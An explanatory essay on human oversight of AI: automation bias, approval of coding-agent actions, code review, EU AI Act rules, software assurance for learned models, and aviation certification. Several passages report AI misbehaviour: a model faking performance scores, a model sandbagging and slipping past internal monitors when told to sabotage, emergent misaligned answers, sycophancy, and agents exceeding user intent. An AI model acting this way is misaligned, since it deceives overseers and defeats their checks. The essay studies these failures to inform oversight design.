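Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). The bias leads to errors of omission, as when a pilot misses a fault because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the computer recommended it. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in both beginners and experts, and in both individuals and teams, and found that training and instructions did not prevent it.

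*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references and ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

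Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The doctors had about twelve minutes per case and were free to ignore the recommendations. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Part of the gap may be the lost benefit of good advice.

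*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that found a much larger effect. In this study, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

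In both experiments, people still followed the advice even though it was wrong far more often than users would tolerate in a real product. Frequent errors are therefore not enough to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers probably also need to find out afterwards which advice was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that relying on AI weakens people's own skill, as Bainbridge feared. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had started to use AI that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over those months.

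### When people and machines do better together

In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which involved over 100,000 women, AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for radiologists. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read the low-risk images. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening with 44% less reading, and a radiologist still decided every case. The radiologists examined the images themselves rather than only approving the AI's conclusions.

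Whether a person benefits from a model's suggestions depends on what they already know. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A 2024 trial with 50 physicians shows how a loss can happen. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher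 than the physicians without it, so evidently many doctors who could have used its answers didn't.

Reviewers also reject good advice, and this does more harm as the machine improves. That is a reason to doubt that human approval will improve the average decision of a highly capable system. Safety depends more on the worst decisions, so a reviewer who lowers the average could still be worth having if he reliably stops disasters, but the evidence on whether reviewers do this is discouraging.

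### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it showed a *permission prompt* by default, asking the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

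A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. If 999 in 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting a task, which is more telling. A plan comes once and describes the work in ordinary language, while permission prompts can come hundreds of times a day. But many users may reject a plan because they want a different result, not because they have spotted a danger.

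To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A *classifier*, an AI model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

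The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier would have missed. Having a person also review every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Like Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, the two checks tended to fail on the same cases.

Anthropic published this study to support a change to its own product. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, who might look harder at a command that could delete their work. But Anthropic's usage data suggest that many users don't want to check commands at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can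 do almost anything on a computer.

Users also give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, that share exceeds 40% by about 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. They may also have learned which tasks need watching.

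Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. It blocks actions that it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to requiring a person's approval. In this mode Claude Code is plainly an agent. Anthropic gathered evidence before dropping the review step, as the fifth tool condition requires, though it was evaluating its own product.

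The classifier makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says people who carefully approve every action might be worse off using the classifier, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if such changes are rare enough for people to read them properly, but the testers' results give little reason to trust a reviewer who has already clicked through fifty prompts.

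### Reviewing the code that agents write

A person can also give approval later, when deciding whether to accept code that an agent has finished. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues can inspect and discuss before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

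The company reached the target after ten months. An active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
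| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| a person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| a review by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer consistently commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading or only a glance, and the records don't show which.

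Despite this, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since reverts would probably have jumped if the lost comments had been preventing many obvious faults.

It is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. The merge rate is how often changes pass review, so it can stay level simply because review has become easier. A revert happens only after someone has noticed a fault and traced it to a change, and a security hole can stay unnoticed for years. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the number of pull requests grew faster, so the share that were reverted did not rise. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, incidents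 and how hard the code will be to maintain.

The company used AI enthusiastically and set no limits on spending, so other firms may differ. Data from public software projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the gap in review rates between those and AI-written pull requests disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. For developers who run fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

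When people do review AI-written code, they don't seem to rush. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. However, there are too few reviewers for the amount of code.

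### A reviewer with 200 requests a day

The following hypothetical uses invented numbers. An agent makes 200 requests a day, and 1 in 1,000 would do harm, so a harmful request arrives every five days on average. The reviewer misses half of them. The number of harmful actions that she approves is

*200 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 0.1 per day*,

or one every ten days. If she misses as many as Anthropic's testers did, about 86%, it becomes one every six days, hardly better than having no reviewer.

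At 30 seconds per request, she spends 100 minutes a day reviewing. Suppose only 10 of the 200 requests are irreversible, such as deleting the last copy of a file or sending an email, and that these are as likely as the rest to be harmful. If the company lets the agent do everything else without asking, she can spend ten minutes on each of these ten requests in the same 100 minutes. Suppose that with the extra time she misses only one harmful request in ten.

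| | She approves all 200 | She approves only the 10 irreversible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each request | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Harmful irreversible action goes ahead | every 200 days | every 1,000 days |
| Harmful reversible action goes ahead | about every 11 days | about every 5 days |

Harmful actions have become almost twice as common, but irreversible ones are one-fifth as common as before. This trade-off is worthwhile if the company notices reversible harm early and has a working rollback.

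The gain on irreversible actions depends entirely on the assumption that the reviewer catches more when she has more time. If she still misses half of the harmful ones, one goes ahead every 200 days as before, and the company has only saved her some work. Harmful requests are still 1 in 1,000 of those she sees, so at ten requests a day she sees one only every 100 days. To keep her alert, the company could plant harmless fakes among the requests and tell her when she misses one, as airports do with X-ray images of weapons. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it, but a fake that the company reveals at once tests the reviewer without damaging anything.

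Someone also has to decide which requests are irreversible. If they misclassify one irreversible request in ten as reversible, a harmful irreversible action goes ahead about once every 526 days instead of once every 1,000. An agent that describes its own requests could cause such mistakes if its descriptions are badly worded or written to win approval.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, but most coding agents fall outside the category. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations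 that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

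Real approval requires understanding and the power to refuse, and Article 14 covers both. It doesn't set a minimum time per decision or require measuring how many errors overseers catch. Its weakest requirement is probably awareness of automation bias, since the doctors in Pakistan had studied the failings of AI for 20 hours and still followed the AI's mistakes.

Critics think such duties can do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable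 and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He would require an agency to show that oversight works before relying on it.

Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 places its main duty on the developer. A company that gives an overseer three seconds per case and no way to check the answer has arguably broken the law, whatever the overseer did. The Act also requires developers to remove risks through design where they can, then add safeguards, and only then rely on information and training, which is close to the order in MIL-STD-882E. How far this protects overseers will depend on what regulators accept as proof of effective oversight. Regulators could ask for a test like the one Anthropic ran, in which someone plants a known error and counts how many people stop it.

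## Which software practices still work when the program is learned?

A reviewer can refuse a bad proposal only if she understands it. Karnofsky expected ordinary software development to make proposals understandable, and he and Yudkowsky argued about whether it would in comments on LessWrong in 2012. Yudkowsky had objected that a program may represent the world in a form no person would recognise. He added that every action has countless consequences, so a report must omit nearly all of them. A plan to free up computer storage might work by overwriting everyone's music, and the report would include this only if the program represented the fact that people care about music.

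Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded very hard in the abstract, but he thought developers dealt with them all the time. He could not have understood a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen showed him the route and roughly why the program had chosen it. He thought that studying a program's output through such an interface and correcting it was faster and safer than trying to prove the program safe before running it, and he asked why the opposite should be true for AGI.

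Yudkowsky answered that AI does not come from generalising normal software, so a programmer who kept extending a route planner to plan more things would not end up with an AI. He also said that most AI algorithms are not humanly understandable. The winner of Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings was a blend of 107 algorithms, and he thought its outputs would be far harder to explain than those of Google Maps. Karnofsky guessed that the winning team had good interfaces for explaining them, but neither of them produced evidence. Yudkowsky also objected more broadly to arguing from a favoured class of examples. Karnofsky likened AGI to Google Maps and the economist Robin Hanson likened it to the industrial revolution, but such comparisons settle nothing because everyone can pick a different one.

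Events have supported both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in part. Today's language models did not develop from route planners, and nobody can follow their calculations line by line. Their developers nevertheless improve them much as Karnofsky described, by running them, looking at the results and training them again. Language models also contain the information that people care about music, which removes some of the difficulty Yudkowsky saw in writing a useful report. But the comparison with ordinary software is too general to show which software safeguards still work. Each safeguard relies on certain properties of the program, and engineers can check whether a large trained model has them.

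### Readable code and complete specifications

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to what its developers want. An engineer can read the program, but the same program can give good or terrible medical advice depending on the weights. An engineer who tried to review the weights would see only numbers.

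Aircraft standards such as DO-178C call for engineers to trace code back to the requirement it fulfils. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers can't do this for a neural network's weights because people can't interpret them. Engineers can still review the ordinary code around a model, which controls what the model receives and which commands it can issue. In an AI agent, that code contains the permissions, so it deserves careful review.

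Learned programs also lack a complete specification, often because nobody could write one, which is why people turned to learning in the first place. The online shop's team could write down that the payment service must never charge twice for the same order, but nobody can describe pixel by pixel what a runway looks like in fog, so engineers train a network on pictures of runways. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that requirements may not fully describe such a system's behaviour, and that this behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. Engineers can specify a success rate, such as recognising 999 runways in 1,000, but that doesn't specify which one the network may miss.

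Companies that make language models publish long documents about how their models should behave. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote over 300,000 dilemmas in which principles from such documents conflict, and put them to twelve models from several companies. The models' answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases, which the researchers linked to gaps and contradictions in the documents. A person can use such a document to judge one answer, but it is too vague to check the whole model against.

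### Repeatable behaviour

Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the outputs of learned systems are neither random nor unpredictable, and that a model responds consistently to similar inputs if these resemble its training data. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, but the people running them can turn that off.

A language model can give different answers to the same request even when its random choice of words is turned off. In September 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. The server handled requests in batches, and the size of a batch affected the order in which it added numbers and therefore how it rounded them. After he rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the server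 ran more slowly. Aircraft have a related problem, because engineers train a network on large computers and then run it on a small one on board, where subtle differences can arise.

Engineers can make a model's behavior repeatable if they accept the drawbacks, and they can then reproduce a fault for an incident review. This helps less than it does with ordinary software, because reproducing a model's mistake doesn't show which other inputs would cause it. By contrast, a programmer who can repeat a double charge in a shop's payment service can trace it to the faulty line of code and see what else that line affects.

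### Local changes

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes a problem with changing learned systems that it calls the CACE principle, for "changing anything changes everything". If engineers give a model a new kind of input and retrain it, the model may use all its other inputs differently too.

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues showed how widely a narrow change in training can affect a language model's behavior. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 further examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Although the examples had nothing to do with ethics or people, the retrained model gave harmful answers to a selected set of ordinary questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave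 humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the examples explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security.

The colleague who reviewed the shop's retry code trusted that it would not alter how the shop calculates tax. After retraining a model, nobody can rely on unrelated behavior staying the same, so developers have to rerun every test. They also have to restart the count of failure-free hours, because they cannot show that the change did not affect reliability.

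### Tests that resemble use

Testers of ordinary software save a lot of work by reading the code. Suppose the painkiller pump's program uses one formula for patients under 40 kilograms and another for everyone else. A tester who has seen this will try weights just below, at and just above 40, and a few others. She can reasonably expect a patient of 71 kilograms to get the same treatment as one of 70. A neural network has no visible boundary of this kind, so she can't tell which other patients a test result applies to.

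Engineers normally measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by the share of its code that the tests run. They learn almost nothing about a neural network from this measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

Statistical testing works better for learned programs, because the rule that *T* failure-free hours put the failure rate below 3/*T* doesn't require anyone to read the code. The rule holds only if somebody detects every failure and future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. A network that sorts parts on one production line may meet both conditions for years. A general-purpose model won't, because people keep finding new uses for it and often can't tell at a glance whether its answer is wrong.

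Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found in 2020 that good test results can also hide differences between models. They trained copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. The copies scored almost equally well on the usual test, but some did much worse than others on unfamiliar data, such as photographs of the retina from a type of camera that was missing from the training set.

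Unlike ordinary software, language models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports.

### Which practices survive

The practices that survive best are those that restrict or record a program from outside, because they never depended on understanding it.

| Practice | With a learned system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | carries over | the limit holds whatever the model outputs, provided someone can list what the task needs |
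| Isolation | carries over | hardware and ordinary software enforce it, provided they have no flaw that the model can exploit |
| Version control | carries over | engineers can store the exact weights, though retraining is unlikely to reproduce them |
| Rollback | carries over | engineers can load the old weights again, but this does not undo past actions |
| Logging | carries over | ordinary software can record every input, output and command |
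| Testing | weakens | a passed test says little about different inputs |
| Staged release | weakens | it finds frequent, visible faults, but each new version may behave differently anywhere |
| Line-by-line review of the logic | loses its object | the logic is in weights that nobody can read |

Companies with the most capable models still use most of these practices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released on 3 September, lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does and writes inside the company, and regression tests, which check that old weaknesses have not come back. Isolation needs more care than before because, according to the same document, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has suitable tools and access. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep the protection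 mechanism small and inspect it line by line still applies, but the model it confines may now be better at finding flaws than the inspectors are.

Testing and staged release can miss a fault that rollback then removes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage poor ideas. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. According to OpenAI's review, the automated tests had looked good, and a small number of users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began restoring the old version three days later.

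The trial probably worked as designed, since it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. The shop's team could list in advance the main ways a payment might go wrong, but OpenAI's engineers had many more possible problems to consider, because an update can change how the model talks about anything.

### Written reasoning as an interface

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering a hard question. Developers and monitoring programs read this text to find out what a model is doing, since nobody can read the weights. The text is the closest thing to the interface Karnofsky had in mind, and it is partly genuine because the model uses the steps it has written to produce later ones.

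A map display is more trustworthy than a model's description of its own reasoning. Programmers wrote the code that draws the planner's chosen route on the screen, so they can check that it draws the right one. Nobody wrote the connection between the model's weights and its description. The model can calculate something without writing it down, or write down something that had little influence on its answer.

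OpenAI reported that Astra has lower *monitorability* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader of its written reasoning is less able to tell what the model is doing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's fuller safety document as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

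These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, some of the improvement may only reflect less revealing reasoning.

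A design change could make the interface worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times before writing the next word, so more of the calculation can happen without text. The experts feared that competitors would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of the steps, but they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Google Maps never had this problem, because its makers had no reason to give up the map to get a faster route planner.

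### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research tries to work out from a model's internal numbers what it is calculating. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, *h*, for every word or part of a word, and it uses the list from the final layer to choose what to write. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* would alter the final list, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand sample texts:

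*J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h*.

The averaging separates what an internal pattern generally disposes the model to say from what the pattern happens to do in one text. To read a particular *h*, the researchers multiply it by *J* and convert the result into word scores the same way the model does at the end. The highest-scoring words are those that this internal state tends to make the model say, now or later. They call the patterns they find this way the *J-space*.

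Anthropic gave its model Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete, and Claude answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing the pattern changed the answer as one would predict.

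The method has already helped with safety checks. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. In another model, which Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "fake" and "secretly" at the start of answers that looked unremarkable.

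The lens still gives a narrow view of the model. According to Anthropic, more than nine-tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside the J-space, which can hold a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude could no longer reason in several steps, but it still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The lens does not show the activity behind those remaining abilities. Gurnee and colleagues add that readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and that the basic method detects only concepts that correspond to a single *token*, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic was studying its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

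A list of words also gives an engineer less information than the report that Karnofsky's tool was supposed to provide. The map display showed where a route went, how long it would take and what the alternatives were. An engineer who sees the word "manipulation" knows that something needs investigating, but not what will happen if she lets the model continue. Interpretability is currently better at warning of a possible problem than at explaining what a model plans to do.

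### Learned components in aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators can't wait for a full explanation of neural networks, because manufacturers already want to use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says such systems gain their abilities "by learning rather than design", without the principles that guide traditional engineering. Regulators have responded by keeping the learned part small and surrounding it with things engineers understand.

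Engineers start by freezing the model, which lets them test the same weights that the aircraft will use. The FAA's first approvals will cover only this "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and not "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. Even with a frozen model, engineers must reassess the evidence if they change the computer that runs it.

Engineers also restrict the model to an *operational design domain*, a list of the conditions it is meant for, such as daylight landings on paved runways with visibility above 5 kilometres. The training data must cover this domain, and separate test data must represent it. *Learning assurance*, EASA's framework for checking data and training, depends on that list. Yet *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domain, and proposes a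 method.

The remaining protection is an ordinary program that runs beside the model and rejects dangerous outputs. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway. A conventional monitor compares this estimate with the position from the radio landing system and discards it if the two differ by more than 30 metres. The monitor is an interlock, and engineers can specify, read and test it even though they can't read the network. EASA expects some additional safety measures where people can't fully explain a model's logic, and it is exploring whether monitors like this could count as accepted evidence.

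The network needs a monitor even after it does well in tests. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test pictures, its error rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At one picture a second, that still allows about one mistake an hour. In real flight, the mistakes would probably come in clusters because successive pictures look alike, and a cluster during a landing is worse than the same number of mistakes spread over a week.

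A cruise-altitude adviser from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace was an early test of this approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it uses a small neural network instead of a slower conventional algorithm to recommend an altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the program is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Collins and the FAA chose it because a failure would have minor consequences, which put it at level D of the five software levels. They agreed in an official document on what evidence would show that the network was acceptable. The FAA intends to start with such advisory functions and expand as confidence grows, which is close to Karnofsky's condition that people drop a review step only after the software has been shown to work.

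The main industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is similarly cautious. In a draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only frozen models trained by *supervised learning*, meaning on examples with known right answers. It goes no higher than level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could bring an aircraft down. EASA has also said it will not initially accept learned components at levels A and B.

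None of this guidance was final by early October 2026. The two organisations had hoped to publish the standard in June, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June EASA (2026) released a third version of its technical guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August. This version adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and considers aircraft operations with no person present.

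ISO 21448, an international standard for carmakers published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car's system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Uber's car in Tempe had this kind of flaw, since its designers had not provided for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Under the standard, developers look for hazardous situations and try to reduce both the known ones and those no one has thought of yet. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the approach to AI components, including the data behind them, and calls for a reasoned argument that the component is safe enough. The letters PAS mark it as provisional, and ISO must review it within three years.

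### Why general-purpose models fit badly

A network that recommends cruise altitudes receives a few measurements with known ranges, but a language model accepts any text, so its operating domain has no natural boundary. EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system is for and what people should not use it for. The maker of a general-purpose model can answer only loosely, because customers decide later how to use it. The model's training data are also far too large for people to check in the way that aviation guidance expects, and the first edition of the aviation standard does not cover reinforcement learning, which companies now use in training such models.

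The monitor is even harder to build. A short conventional program can compare two estimates of an aircraft's position, but no short program can decide whether any given command on a programmer's computer is harmful. Anthropic therefore uses another learned model to check Claude Code's commands. This may well be the best check available, but engineers can't read or specify it any better than the model it checks, and both models may fail to recognize the same harms.

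Companies also replace their models every few months, and each replacement needs new evidence. They could freeze one version and confine it to a narrow task, such as sorting reports from maintenance crews into ten categories. Engineers could then define the inputs, measure the error rate and add a conventional check, but the company would give up the generality that made the model attractive.

For software that aviation companies use in their own work, EASA says a tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk. An airline could then let a language model draft a maintenance schedule if an engineer independently checks that each item is right. This removes the need to understand the model, but it saves little work if checking takes as long as writing the schedule,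 and it fails if the engineer starts approving items without checking them.

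## What happened when learned systems were allowed to act?

An airline uses a model as a tool if an engineer checks every line of the schedule the model drafts. ChatGPT also began as a tool, because in 2022 it could only produce text for someone to read. Developers soon connected language models to web browsers, files and command lines, and by July 2026 OpenAI was starting tens of thousands of agents in one round of tests. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had expected this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents are worth more money than tools and that the ability to act makes a system more capable.

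### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument starts from what customers want. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving there. A person who approves each step also limits how fast everything else can go. Suppose approval takes a share *h* of the total time, and engineers make the rest of the process *s* times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

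*1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)*,

which can never exceed 1/*h*. This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. In Gwern's example, human oversight takes half the time that a trading program needs for a decision. However fast the program becomes, the firm can't trade more than twice as fast as before, and a competitor that removes the person has no such limit.

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Chess suits his argument unusually well, because everyone can see who won and a lost game hurts nobody.

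Gwern accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, and the evidence from aviation so far supports him. The cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace leaves the decision to the pilot, and its makers needed a regulator's agreement before they could go further. Companies could sell coding agents without anyone's prior approval.

### Does acting make a system more capable?

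Gwern offers a short proof of the claim about capability. An agent can always choose to do nothing except report, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He adds the condition that the agent has enough experience to learn when to stop acting.

His examples show why acting might help. Random movements of a robot arm almost never grip anything, so a program cannot learn to grip from them, however many it is given. The program has to try a movement, learn from the result and try a better one. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It then played against itself, reached positions that were in none of the human games in its data, and improved from professional to superhuman strength.

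Many of his other examples are actions only in a loose sense. He counts a neural network as acting when it spends longer on the difficult part of a picture. By that standard, A* acts when it chooses which junction to examine next, yet a route planner that uses it only draws a map. AlphaGo's practice games also stayed inside a computer. He makes a good case that a capable system needs to try things out, but he doesn't show that it needs authority over anything people would mind losing.

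Language models complicate the argument further, because they acquired a lot of general ability just by predicting text. Gwern noticed that GPT-3, an early model trained only to predict, could imitate agents convincingly. This also counts against Karnofsky, whose safeguard was a line of code between calculating and executing. A model that has learned to write like an agent can become one as soon as somebody connects its output to a command line.

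### How the 2012 predictions fared

Karnofsky had written that a tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", and Yudkowsky had doubted it. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, people revisited the debate and disagreed about who had been right. One credited Karnofsky with anticipating systems that answer and don't act, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since neither had expected so much general ability with so little agency. A third expected agents by default and promised to admit a serious mistake if the best systems of 2028 still couldn't take long series of actions without people.

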